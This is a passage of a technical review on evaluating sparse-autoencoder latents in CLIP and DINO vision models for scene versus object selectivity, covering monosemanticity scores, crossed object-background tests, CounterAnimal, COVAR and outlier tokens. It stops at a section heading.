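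The score of the snow unit also depends on the collection. Suppose that a share p of the snowy pictures show huskies, and that every other snowy picture has an object of its own. In a large collection, the snow unit then scores

MS = 0.3 + 0.5p²

The snow unit's score is 0.43 if half the snowy pictures show huskies, 0.71 if nine tenths do, and 0.8 if all do, which is the same as the husky-in-snow unit's score. The snow unit is identical in every case, but it scores highest on the collection where it is hardest to distinguish from a conjunction unit.

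A perfect snow latent, equally active on every snowy picture and inactive elsewhere, scores exactly the average similarity between the snowy pictures in the collection. That average, not 1, is therefore the right benchmark for a supposed snow latent. A much higher score would suggest that the latent responds to something narrower than snow.

The real similarities may favor scene units more or less than 0.3 and 0.8 do, depending on how much weight DINOv2 gives to surroundings. It may give them little, since the "wrong" background lowered DINOv2's accuracy much less than CLIP's in the Waterbirds tests by Balasubramanian and colleagues. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier can ignore information that an embedding contains.

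One of the best-scoring latents has the same ambiguity. The researchers show two latents with an MS of about 0.9, one for close-up pictures of koalas and one for hockey. Hockey pictures usually contain both players and ice, so the hockey latent would score about the same whether it responded to the players, to the ice rink, or only to the two together.

Some evidence also suggests that MS is higher for narrower concepts. In the preprint, the researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and sized its nested groups of latents to match the levels of biological classification. The group of three latents that has to reconstruct every image by itself had an average MS of 0.06, while the last and largest group had 0.24. The top images for latents in the last group also came from the most closely related species. A latent for all birds could have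 one clear meaning and still score lower than one for a single family of birds. The same may be true of latents for snow, water and night, which are also broad concepts.

### Why every raw neuron scores 0.01

The score of the raw neurons is probably weak evidence of what they respond to. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most images, so those images have no weight in the average. A raw coordinate of the residual stream or the final embedding can be positive or negative, and few images are near its minimum. If its values range from −4 to 4 and most images are near 0, rescaling to the range 0 to 1 moves those images to about 0.5. Each pair of them then has a weight of about 0.25, and the collection has more than a billion pairs.

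Suppose that a raw neuron reached its maximum activation on 100 pictures of snow, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the others, and had an activation of 0.5 on the other 49,900 images. If all other pairs had an average similarity of 0.0135, the neuron's MS would also be 0.0135 to four decimal places, even though its top 100 images all showed snow.

The MS of a raw neuron seems to be roughly the average similarity of the whole collection, whatever the neuron responds to. With DINOv2 as the external encoder, the reported average for raw neurons was 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. With CLIP ViT-B as the external encoder, it was 0.48, close to the average similarity of 0.52 that Filus and Pokuciński measured for a CLIP model of that size on other pictures.

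The gap between 0.01 and 0.82 exaggerates how much an SAE improves on the raw neurons, although the published examples of their top images do look mixed, which suggests that the neurons are not monosemantic. A fairer comparison would give zero weight to all but the strongest activations, with the same cut-off for raw neurons and latents. It could also score the positive and negative sides of each raw neuron separately, as Cammarata does for language models. A first check is possible with the released benchmark, which contains the activations of every unit in the user study on all 50,000 validation images, along with people's choices.

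The baseline also matters when comparing scores from different external encoders. In the Matryoshka SAE with 3,072 latents, the average MS was 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. Rescaling each average so that the raw neurons' score becomes 0 and a score of 1 stays at 1 gives 0.22 for DINOv2 and 0.27 for CLIP, so most of the difference comes from the baseline.

CLIP might still score scene units differently from DINOv2. Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP's embeddings of bird composites group first by background, so CLIP may rate a husky and a bus as more similar when both are in snow. The user study doesn't show which encoder is better, because people agreed with the two about equally often. Using one CLIP model to score another is also somewhat circular, since both could confuse objects with settings in the same way.

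### Latents that are active on very few images

MS can instead be too high for latents that are rarely active. If a latent is active on only two images, only that pair has any weight, so the MS is the similarity between them. Two nearly identical photographs then give a score close to 1, even though they are too few to establish what the latent means. The code leaves a latent unscored only if fewer than two images activate it.

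Wide dictionaries contain many rarely active latents. In the dictionary with 49,152 latents, about 22 are active on a typical image. Over 50,000 images, each latent is active on an average of 23 images, and many must be active on fewer. In the dictionary with 768 latents, the average is about 1,300 images.

With so few images, extreme scores become more likely in both directions. As the dictionaries grew, the best score rose from 0.82 to 1.00 and the lowest fell from 0.01 to −0.12. Wide dictionaries may also contain latents that really are narrower, so some scores near 1.00 may not come from near-duplicates. A best score should always be reported with the number of images used to compute it, especially for settings that are rare in ImageNet, such as an office at night, where a few photographs could determine the score.

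### The Tversky score

In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński proposed the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs no external encoder. They named it after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two things in terms of the features they share and the features only one of them has. TMS uses the SAE's own latents as the features of an image.

Let B_n be the set of latents that are active on image n, meaning that each exceeds its average activation in training. The similarity of images n and m is

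T = |B_n ∩ B_m| / (|B_n ∩ B_m| + α|B_n \ B_m| + β|B_m \ B_n|)

The numerator counts the latents active on both images, and the other two terms in the denominator count those active on only one. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so T is the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either image. A latent's TMS is the average of T over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

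Their main argument for TMS is that MS depends too much on the external encoder. They scored SAEs for three models (CLIP, DINOv3 and the image-text model BLIP2), using each model in turn as the external encoder. As the encoder, CLIP always gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever model the SAE came from. The average similarities between images follow the same order, with BLIP2 in between at 0.33.

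TMS and MS mostly agree when the external encoder has a low baseline. For DINOv3, the rank correlation between the two scores was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The scores can still disagree about individual latents. The top images of one DINOv3 latent mix islands with musical instruments, and those of another mix animals, textures, boats and food. Their TMS values were 0.12 and 0.05, but both had an MS of about 0.3, and the more mixed latent's was slightly higher. An obviously mixed latent can therefore have the same MS as the snow unit in the invented example.

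TMS is still biased against scene units. Suppose that ten latents are active on every image. Two snowy pictures with different objects might share two of them, giving T = 2/18, or 0.11, while two pictures of huskies in snow might share seven, giving T = 7/13, or 0.54. The snow unit would then score 0.11 and the husky-in-snow unit 0.54. A unit for ten huskies in snow and ten espresso machines would score about 0.28, if pictures of different subjects share only that unit. MS ranks these three units in the same order.

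The bias follows from the reasoning behind the score. Filus and Pokuciński expect a selective latent to be active on images that also share its usual context. Their example is a latent for bird wings, which often appears together with latents for beaks and feathers. But an object-invariant snow unit doesn't consistently appear with any particular object latents. The more the objects in snowy images vary, the lower the unit's TMS will be.

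In the extreme case where two images share only the unit itself and each has K active latents, TMS is 1/(2K − 1), which is 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 64. Filus and Pokuciński found clearly higher scores for TopK SAEs with K = 10 than with larger K. Part of this difference may come from having fewer active latents per image rather than from meaning.

The size of the bias also depends on the dictionary. If it has many latents for scene properties, such as bare trees, overcast light and frozen ground, two snowy pictures will share more latents and the snow unit will score higher. An SAE trained on ImageNet probably has more latents for objects than for scenes. Filus and Pokuciński suggest also checking how much the embeddings of a latent's images vary, to guard against misleading overlaps. This would not help a scene unit, since pictures of different objects in snow vary a lot.

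They also tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing latents. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier on the latents, set the most important latents for a class to zero, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. Across the 18 CLIP SAEs, the drop in accuracy from removing four latents had a correlation of 0.86 with the average TMS and 0.65 with the average MS. When they removed 32 latents, neither correlation was significant. For DINOv3, MS predicted the drop slightly better than TMS did.

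These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they do not show that a high-scoring latent matters more than a low-scoring one in the same SAE. K could also explain much of the result. With a smaller K, images have fewer active latents, so removing one takes away more of the information, and TMS also tends to be higher. The test used the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet as targets, so it does not show whether the scores predict the effect of removing a scene latent.

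### Geographic distance as a measure of similarity

The formula for MS works with any measure of similarity between two images, and a latent can score high with one measure and low with another. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* for location encoders, networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. They trained SAEs on these vectors and scored each latent twice. The visual score was MS on pictures taken at the locations. For the geographic score, GeoMS, they replaced visual similarity with the inverse of the distance between two locations over the Earth's surface, so a latent scores high if the locations that activate it are close together.

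They describe several latents for an encoder called Climplicit:

| Latent | What activates it | Visually coherent | Geographically coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 | Rainforest in the Amazon basin | Yes | Yes |
| 757 | Deserts in Australia | Yes | Yes |
| 102 | Farmland and deserts in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa | No | Yes |
| 823 | A wedding canopy and a dance scene in the Middle East | No | Yes |
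| 30 | Natural landscapes in Europe, often with animals | Yes | Only broadly |

Betti and colleagues call latents 102 and 823 polysemantic because their pictures are varied. But each could have a single meaning as a location unit, because farmland and desert can belong to the same region. What counts as one concept therefore depends on the similarity measure. A hypothetical Tokyo latent in CLIP, whose pictures show shop signs, taxis and overhead wires, would score low on MS and high on GeoMS.

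The location encoders take only a pair of coordinates as input, so they have no foreground objects to confuse with a setting. These results therefore do not show that CLIP has location latents. They are another reason for caution about high visual scores, because some of the ten latents with the highest visual MS on satellite images responded to image artefacts around Greenland. A CLIP latent could similarly score well because its pictures share a border, a film grain or a white studio background.

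### What a scene-based score would do

The same substitution would give a score for scenes. Let g_nm be the similarity of the surroundings in images n and m, ignoring the main object:

SceneMS = Σ r_nm g_nm / Σ r_nm

In the example with 20 images per unit, suppose g is 0.8 for any two snowy pictures, 0.8 for any two kitchens with espresso machines, and 0 for a snowy picture and a kitchen. The snow unit's score rises from 0.30 to 0.80 while the polysemantic unit's stays at 0.38, so the snow unit now correctly ranks higher. But the husky-in-snow unit also scores 0.80, because all its pictures show snow. SceneMS would remove the penalty for varied objects without testing for object invariance.

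A second score for object similarity could help separate the husky-in-snow unit from the snow unit. If h_nm is the similarity of the main objects, the husky-in-snow unit would have a high average h and the snow unit a low one. A promising scene latent would combine a high scene score with a low object score. But if every snowy picture in the collection shows a husky, both units have the same two scores, and only controlled object swaps could distinguish them.

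The right g also depends on which kind of background the unit is supposed to represent:

| Kind of background | Possible measure of similarity | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Region outside the object | Similarity of embeddings after masking the object | Accompanying objects remain in the picture |
| Kind of place | Agreement between the predictions of a scene classifier | The classifier may recognise a kitchen by its stove |
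| Condition, such as snow or night | Agreement between labels for weather and time of day | Someone has to label the images |
| Geographic location | Distance between the places | Unrelated scenes in the same city count as similar |
| Photographic backdrop | Similarity of colour and texture outside the object | A white sheet resembles a snowfield |

A poor match would recreate the original problem. If g measured the kind of place, a snow unit that was active on streets, forests and mountains would get a low score because the places vary, just as it loses points under MS because the objects vary.

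Masking the object leaves a hole shaped like the object, and an encoder may recognise a husky from its outline. Filling the hole with generated scenery would hide the outline but could add details that were not in the photograph. Either change should apply only to the images used to measure similarity. The unit's activations should come from the original photographs, because the aim is to find out what the unit responds to when an object is present.

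## Testing whether a neuron keeps its meaning when the object changes

The direct test of object invariance is to show CLIP every combination of object and background from a set of each, and record the neuron's activation on each image.

### Splitting the activation into object, background and interaction

Statisticians analyse a grid like this with a two-way analysis of variance. Let a(o, s) be the unit's average activation on pictures of object o in setting s, for n_O objects and n_S settings. It can be written as

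a(o, s) = m + A(o) + B(s) + C(o, s)

Here m is the average over the whole grid, A(o) is the average for object o minus m, and B(s) is the average for setting s minus m. The interaction C(o, s) is whatever the other terms leave over. In a complete grid, the squared deviations from m add up exactly:

Σ (a − m)² = n_S Σ A(o)² + n_O Σ B(s)² + Σ C(o, s)²

Dividing each term on the right by the left-hand side gives the shares of the variance that come from the object, the background and the interaction. For a dog and a car on snow and grass, three simple units would give these results:

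| Unit | Dog on snow | Car on snow | Dog on grass | Car on grass | Background share | Object share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog in snow | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For the dog-in-snow unit, the grid average is 1. Snow averages 2 and grass 0, so B is 1 for snow and −1 for grass. Dogs average 2 and cars 0, so A is 1 for dogs and −1 for cars. Adding the grid average, A and B gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for a dog on snow. The actual value is 4, so the interaction is 1. A, B and the interaction are each 1 or −1 in every cell, so each of the three sums of squares is 4, out of a total of 12.

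A larger grid separates the units more clearly. A unit that is active in only one cell has a background share of (n_S − 1)/(n_O n_S − 1). With 33 objects and 20 backgrounds, this share is only 3%, and the interaction accounts for 92%. A true snow unit still has a background share of 1.

A unit can have a high background share and still have more than one meaning. For example, a unit that is active on both snow and kitchens, whatever the object, would get all its variance from the background. Testing for a single meaning therefore also requires looking at the individual values of B(s). For a snow unit, B(s) should be high for snow and equally low for every other background.

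Real units will usually fall between these extremes. In the earlier additive example of a husky and a mailbox in snow and on a street, background accounts for 83% of the latent's variance, object for 15% and their interaction for 2%. All of the interaction comes from the ReLU, so the shares are also worth computing before the ReLU is applied.

Each cell also needs many photographs. With only one, C(o, s) includes ordinary differences between pictures, such as how much snow is visible, so a small study could easily mistake a good snow unit for a conjunction unit. Suppose a perfect snow unit's activation averages 4 on one snowy background and 0 on 19 others, and varies around these averages from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 1. In the grid with 33 objects, the background would account for only about 45% of the variance with one photograph per cell, but for more than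 97% with 50.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Most studies look at top-activating images instead of changing the object. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, evaluates SAE latents by "concept coverage", or how consistently one concept appears in the images that activate a latent most strongly. This method works poorly when the object and the setting usually occur together.

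Suppose that 95% of the snowy pictures in a collection show dogs. If a snow unit's activation doesn't depend on the object, each of its top 16 images has a 95% chance of showing a dog. The chance that all 16 show dogs is 44%, and in that case they can't be distinguished from the top images of a dog-in-snow unit. If 99% of the snowy pictures show dogs, the chance rises to 85%.

A unit that responds strongly to snow behind any object can also be mistaken for a conjunction unit. If dogs add a little to its activation, as huskies do in the additive example, dogs in snow will fill the top of the ranking even when only half the snowy pictures contain a dog. In both cases, pictures of cars in snow and dogs on grass would help tell the two kinds of unit apart, but they may be far down the ranking or missing from the collection.

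### Empty scenes, isolated objects and unfamiliar objects

A snow unit should also be active on an empty snowfield, but not on a dog with no background. A dog-in-snow unit should be inactive on the empty snowfield. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made both kinds of image from Waterbirds by placing the cut-out birds on uniform grey and keeping the original scenes without birds.

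Uniform grey is a kind of backdrop, so a unit for studio backgrounds should respond to it. In an empty scene, the place becomes the subject of the picture rather than its background, so a unit might respond to a snowfield on its own but not to the same snow behind a bus.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a striking example of how little the empty-scene check can guarantee. They reversed the usual Waterbirds task and trained ResNet-50 networks, already trained on ImageNet, to predict land or water while the type of bird served as the misleading clue. The worst-group accuracies in percent were:

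| Training pictures where bird matches background | Test pictures with birds | Test pictures without birds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| 95% | 77.4 | 93.1 |
| 100% | 36.1 | 92.7 |

Even the network trained without mismatched birds recognised empty lakes and forests almost perfectly. It failed when a bird of the wrong type was present, because it had also learned to use the bird as evidence about the place. These results come from the whole predictions of supervised classifiers, not from single units in CLIP. But a CLIP unit for water could likewise pass the empty-scene check and still depend heavily on ducks.

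Kirichenko and colleagues also found that, in networks trained on the usual bird task, the output score for a full picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the scene alone. If a unit behaved this way, its dependence on the bird would appear in the object share, not the interaction.

The last check is whether the unit can detect the setting behind objects that weren't used to choose the unit. One picks a threshold using some of the objects and measures precision and recall on the others. Precision is the fraction of pictures above the threshold that show snow, and recall is the fraction of snowy pictures that are above the threshold. A dog-in-snow unit can have perfect precision, but if dogs are one of ten equally common objects, its recall for snow is at most 10%. On held-out objects that include no dogs, its recall is zero.

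Precision also depends on how common snow is in the test. Suppose a unit detects 90% of snowy pictures and is wrongly active on 5% of the rest. Its precision is 95% if half the pictures show snow, but only 49% if one in 20 does. A report of precision should always include the proportion of snowy pictures.

### Background concepts with varied birds

The closest published practice to the crossed test comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. They looked for directions whose best-matching descriptions share a background but name different birds. Their directions are not SAE latents. They come from a singular value decomposition of the image embeddings, followed by a rotation:

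1. Collect the embeddings of all the images in a matrix and rescale its rows and columns.
2. Keep the 50 perpendicular directions that account for most of the matrix.
3. Rotate these directions together so that each image has a few large coordinates and many small ones. This is the Varimax rotation, an old technique from factor analysis.

Each rotated direction is a "concept", and an image's coordinate along it serves as the concept's activation. The model was CLIP ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 coordinates.

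For Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues generated captions that each combine a type of bird with a type of background, then ranked the captions by their coordinate on each concept. They classed a concept as background if its top captions shared a setting but varied in species. Of the six concepts they illustrate, some correspond to a bird's features, others to the environment, and one to the presence of several birds.

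This is in effect a crossed test on captions. It should exclude a concept for ducks on water, because that concept's top captions would all name ducks. But it uses only the top captions and does not split the variance, so it can miss a moderate dependence on the bird. It also tests text embeddings, which were closer to additive than image embeddings in the experiments by Uselis and colleagues. A direction's response could therefore depend on the bird in pictures even if it does not in captions.

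Zhao and colleagues run statistical tests, but only to check whether CLIP's embeddings have preferred directions at all. For comparison, they rotate each image's vector independently at random, which destroys any shared direction. They then compute, for both the real and the rotated data, the average size of the excess kurtosis, which measures how far the coordinates depart from a bell curve, and the highest value that the Varimax rotation can reach.

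ImageNet embeddings scored far above the rotated versions on both tests. The p-values were 0.62 and 0.81 for CLIP embeddings of pure noise images, and 0.55 and 0.60 for random vectors that had not passed through CLIP, so the tests found no structure in either. The team repeated the tests with five random seeds and different numbers of directions. This is good evidence that the structure as a whole is not noise, but it does not show that a particular water concept would reappear in directions fitted to another set of images.

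Zhao and colleagues prove that the method's rotation recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and sign, if the concepts' coordinates are statistically independent and have heavy tails. The proof does not apply to the Waterbirds training set, where the coordinates for "waterbird" and "water" are strongly dependent and telling the two concepts apart matters most.

Removing the background concepts did help CLIP's zero-shot classification. Besides Waterbirds, the team used iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, where the misleading clue is the camera's location. There they chose the concepts by comparing them with descriptions of animals and of places. The results in percent were:

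| Embedding | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, average recall per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 38.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5 | 39.0 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Rebuilt without background concepts | 89.6 | 60.7 | 18.8 | 0.6 |

On Waterbirds, rebuilding the embedding alone changed little, so nearly all of the 22.6-point gain in the worst group came from removing the chosen concepts. The comparison does not include removing the same number of random concepts, which would show how much the choice mattered.

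The edited embedding's accuracy on iWildCam tripled, but this may be mainly because it predicted a common class more often. Its average recall across the 182 classes was 0.6%, and a classifier that gave the same answer for every picture would get 1/182, or 0.55%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a simple object swap using vector arithmetic. They took the concept for groups of dogs, subtracted the one for a single dog and added the one for a bird. The resulting direction retrieved pictures and captions of groups of birds. Subtracting "dog" from "dog in snow" and adding "bus" would be a quick check on a scene property, though one success would be weak evidence about other objects.

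### CounterAnimal and its accuracy gaps

A crossed test needs pictures of the same objects in different settings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal from ordinary photographs on iNaturalist. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal, removed unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand with 14 categories, such as snow, grass, water and sky. Each animal has an "easy" group of photographs with one background and a "hard" group with another. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

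For the CLIP model that they used to build the dataset, accuracy on polar bears fell from 97.6% on snow to 70.9% on grass. For vultures it fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Every other CLIP model also did worse on the hard photographs, as these examples show:

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, used to build the dataset | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
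| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Larger models and models trained on more carefully filtered data had smaller gaps, but more data alone did not reliably reduce the gap. ImageNet classifiers were less affected than CLIP, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset captures biases specific to CLIP's training.

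The way the animals and backgrounds were selected makes these gaps hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues kept an animal only if the first model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds, then labeled the background with the highest accuracy easy and the one with the lowest hard. With an average of about 146 photographs per group, if the true accuracy were 70% on each of three backgrounds, chance would produce an average difference of about 6 points between the best and the worst. Chance can't explain gaps of 25 points, but it inflates all the gaps for the model used for the selection.

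Testing other models does not fully solve the problem, because they are tested on the same photographs. If the vultures in trees are more distant or partly hidden, every model will classify them less accurately, however it uses the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found evidence of this with OCCAM, a method that uses masks to isolate the object before classifying it. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps stayed at around 10% and 6% with or without OCCAM, so background clues can't be the whole reason for them.

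*Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026) introduces CCI, a method that groups an image's patch tokens into seven clusters, blocks attention to one cluster at a time, and measures how much the image's similarity to a label falls. CCI counts an error as background-driven if the regions that matter most for the wrong label lie mainly outside the object.

By this measure, ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background caused only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors, respectively. Errors caused by the background therefore affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar-looking animals.

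This probably underestimates the effect of the background. Suppose CLIP can barely tell a polar bear from a brown bear by its body and normally relies on snow to distinguish them. If a polar bear is on grass, CLIP may label it "brown bear" based mainly on its body. CCI would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the missing snow caused the mistake. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* also describes blocking attention only in the final transformer block. By then, the tokens covering the bear may already contain information about its surroundings.

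CounterAnimal is limited for testing single units because each animal appears on only two of the 14 backgrounds. Polar bears appear on snow and grass, black swans on water and earth, and vultures in the sky and in trees. Most cells of the grid are therefore empty, and the variance formula does not apply directly. One can still measure how much a snow unit's activation falls from snow to grass for polar bears, and check whether it falls similarly for other animals with a snow group.

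### COVAR's complete grid

*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a dataset that covers every combination of 33 object classes and 20 settings. It starts with 50 ImageNet photographs from each class. The classes include zebras, slugs, dishwashers and submarines. An image-editing model, Emu2, then places the subject of each photograph in all 20 settings, with instructions to leave the foreground unchanged. The settings include a snowy landscape, a desert, a beach, a living room and a city at night. This gives 33,000 pictures, 50 for each combination.

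CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these pictures than on the original photographs. The drop exceeded 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (a bird that lives by streams), but there was little or no drop for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes. The background caused about 15.6% of the errors, compared with 6.7% in CounterAnimal. Because the baseline photographs are unedited, the drop includes any harm the editing itself did to accuracy. A better baseline would be the same objects edited into their usual settings.

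Forty-one people rated the edited pictures 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the main object. The participants did not rate the backgrounds, so it is less certain that a "snowy landscape" behind a dishwasher looks like real snow, or that Emu2 didn't add objects that usually go with a setting.

The researchers also listed the classes that CLIP predicted most often for some backgrounds. These included "Arabian camel" for deserts and "bullfrog" for swamps, which they interpret as the background influencing the prediction. But camels and bullfrogs are among the dataset's 33 classes, so some of these predictions are correct, and CLIP may recognise those animals best in their usual settings. CLIP's train predictions for railway tracks are better evidence of the background's influence, because two of the predicted classes, "bullet train" and "freight car", are not in the dataset.

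COVAR combines objects with different settings but does not vary the properties of a setting independently. Night appears only in a city with artificial lights, so the dataset can't distinguish a unit for night from a unit for city lights. Snow appears only in an open landscape. The living room is the only clearly indoor setting, and there is no kitchen. Separating these properties would require more pictures of the same objects in other settings, such as a forest at night and a city by day.

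A crossed test should also keep object size constant or include it as a further factor. In another part of COVAR, when the object was shrunk by extending the picture around it, the proportion of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Object size can also change a snow latent's average activation, as in the earlier pooling example.

Researchers can also build a grid for the properties that interest them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which aims to train classifiers that ignore the background, uses a mask m that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The foreground of picture x is x ⊙ m and the background is x ⊙ (1 − m), where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Adding the foreground of one picture to the background of another gives a new combination of object and background. The second picture should be an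 empty scene, because otherwise parts of its own object may remain visible around the new one.

### The missing test on single latents

No published study appears to have run the full crossed test on single latents of CLIP, but existing work covers parts of it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that any explanation of a vision model must be testable through controlled experiments, which is the principle behind the crossed test. *From What to How* (2025) automatically flags components of CLIP that contribute unusually strongly to a class, then relies on people to inspect them. This found more than 220 problem cases, some involving misleading visual clues, but inspecting a component does not show how it would respond to another object in the same setting.

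*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) comes closer in some respects. It tests concept directions in the final embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, using datasets including Waterbirds and CounterAnimal. One of its measures, cross-concept robustness, tests whether a direction still detects its concept after another concept's direction is removed from the embedding. Checking whether "water" is still detectable after removing "waterbird" is related to object invariance, but it changes the embedding rather than the image, so it does not show how a unit responds when a different object is present. The SAE directions also generally combine several latents (16 in one method), so a direction could score well even if its latents each depend on a particular object.

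COVAR would be enough for a first attempt at the crossed test. Passing its 33,000 pictures once through CLIP and an existing SAE would give the activations of every latent, and the shares could be computed from these with simple averages. The main risk is that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will have a high background share by luck, especially those that are active on only a few pictures. To check for this, one could choose candidates for "snowy landscape" using 16 of the classes, then compute their background share, precision and recall on the other 17.

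## Where in the image a scene neuron gets its evidence

The crossed test requires thousands of edited pictures. SAEs for patch tokens, such as PatchSAE, offer a quicker but less conclusive check, because they show which patches a latent is active on. If a latent is active on the snow around a husky but not on the husky, that is some evidence that it is a snow latent. However, attention mixes information between patches, so information from the husky patches may have made the latent active on the snow.

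### How a background patch comes to describe the object

Information about the object can reach background patches through the CLS token. For example, a patch of snow that attends strongly to the CLS token can receive information about a husky elsewhere in the image, even though none of the patch's pixels show the husky.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, followed this process through the layers of DINOv2-L. They studied background patches that, by the last layer, received more attention from the CLS token than any object patch did. In layer 15, these patches gave about 40% of their own attention to the CLS token, and a few layers later their vectors became unusually long. Blocking all attention from patches to the CLS token reduced the average length of these vectors near the end of the network from 523 to 124, compared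 with a drop from 54 to 49 for ordinary background patches. Information from the CLS token is therefore a major cause of the long vectors, at least in DINOv2-L. The paper reports broadly similar trends in OpenCLIP-L/14.

Blocking the same route in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 also made its patch tokens match the names of what they show more accurately. The average overlap with the correct regions rose from 33.4% to 40.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2012 segmentation benchmark, but only from 5.4% to 6.2% on COCO-Stuff, which labels materials such as grass and sky as well as objects. Most patch tokens on COCO-Stuff therefore still matched the wrong name.

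CLIP's patch tokens outside an object can match a description of it better than the tokens on it. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) describes maps in which text similarity is higher on the background than on the named object. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) ranked the 576 patch tokens of ViT-L/14 by their similarity to a phrase describing one object in the picture, and the tokens on that object were mostly near the bottom.

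Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared patch tokens with the CLS token, which is the model's summary of the image. In an OpenCLIP vision transformer, the patch whose token was most similar to the CLS token was inside the object's bounding box in only 39.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 53.9% for an OpenCLIP ResNet. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, hiding the half of the patches most similar to the CLS token did not reduce accuracy, so the model did not need their pixels to recognise the object.

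### Outlier tokens

The patches with unusually long vectors are called outlier tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) first described them in detail in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, mainly in DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model. About 2% of its patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers usually occurred where a patch looked much like its neighbours, as in a plain background.

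Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. A classifier could identify a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens but only 22.8% for outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. They were better for classifying the whole image, including its setting:

| Token used | SUN scenes | Places205 scenes | ImageNet objects |
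|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 78.6% | 66.4% | 86.0% |
| One outlier token | 78.5% | 55.1% | 69.0% |
| One ordinary patch token | 37.7% | 53.1% | 65.8% |

An outlier token on a blank wall can therefore indicate the kind of place almost as well as the CLS token does. It is unclear why its advantage over an ordinary token is so large on SUN and so small on Places205. Ordinary tokens also contain substantial information about the whole scene, since the right category out of 205 could be picked from a single one more than half the time.

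CLIP models also have outliers, which are patches with unusually long vectors. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found that the small OpenCLIP-B has about as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, or more. They also warn against treating every patch that attracts a lot of attention as an outlier, because some have vectors of ordinary length.

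An outlier's position is a poor guide to its content. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6. By editing the activations of a few such neurons, they could move the outliers to any patches they chose. They could also move them to an extra token outside the image, known as a register, without changing the model's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 71.3%. Accuracy fell by about 20% when they set the same neurons to zero instead, so the model needs the outliers even though it doesn't need them on particular patches.

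Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, reached a different conclusion about DINOv2-small. They trained an SAE on the 2.37% of tokens with the longest vectors in layer 8, and its latents seemed to represent background texture. Removing the five most active latents lowered similarity to the model's original representation by only 0.31%. However, they named the latents by looking at the image patches at the tokens' positions. If those patches show plain background, the names will describe that background whatever the tokens contain. It is also doubtful that these tokens were true outliers, since Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2.

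### How the Contextual Dependency Score works

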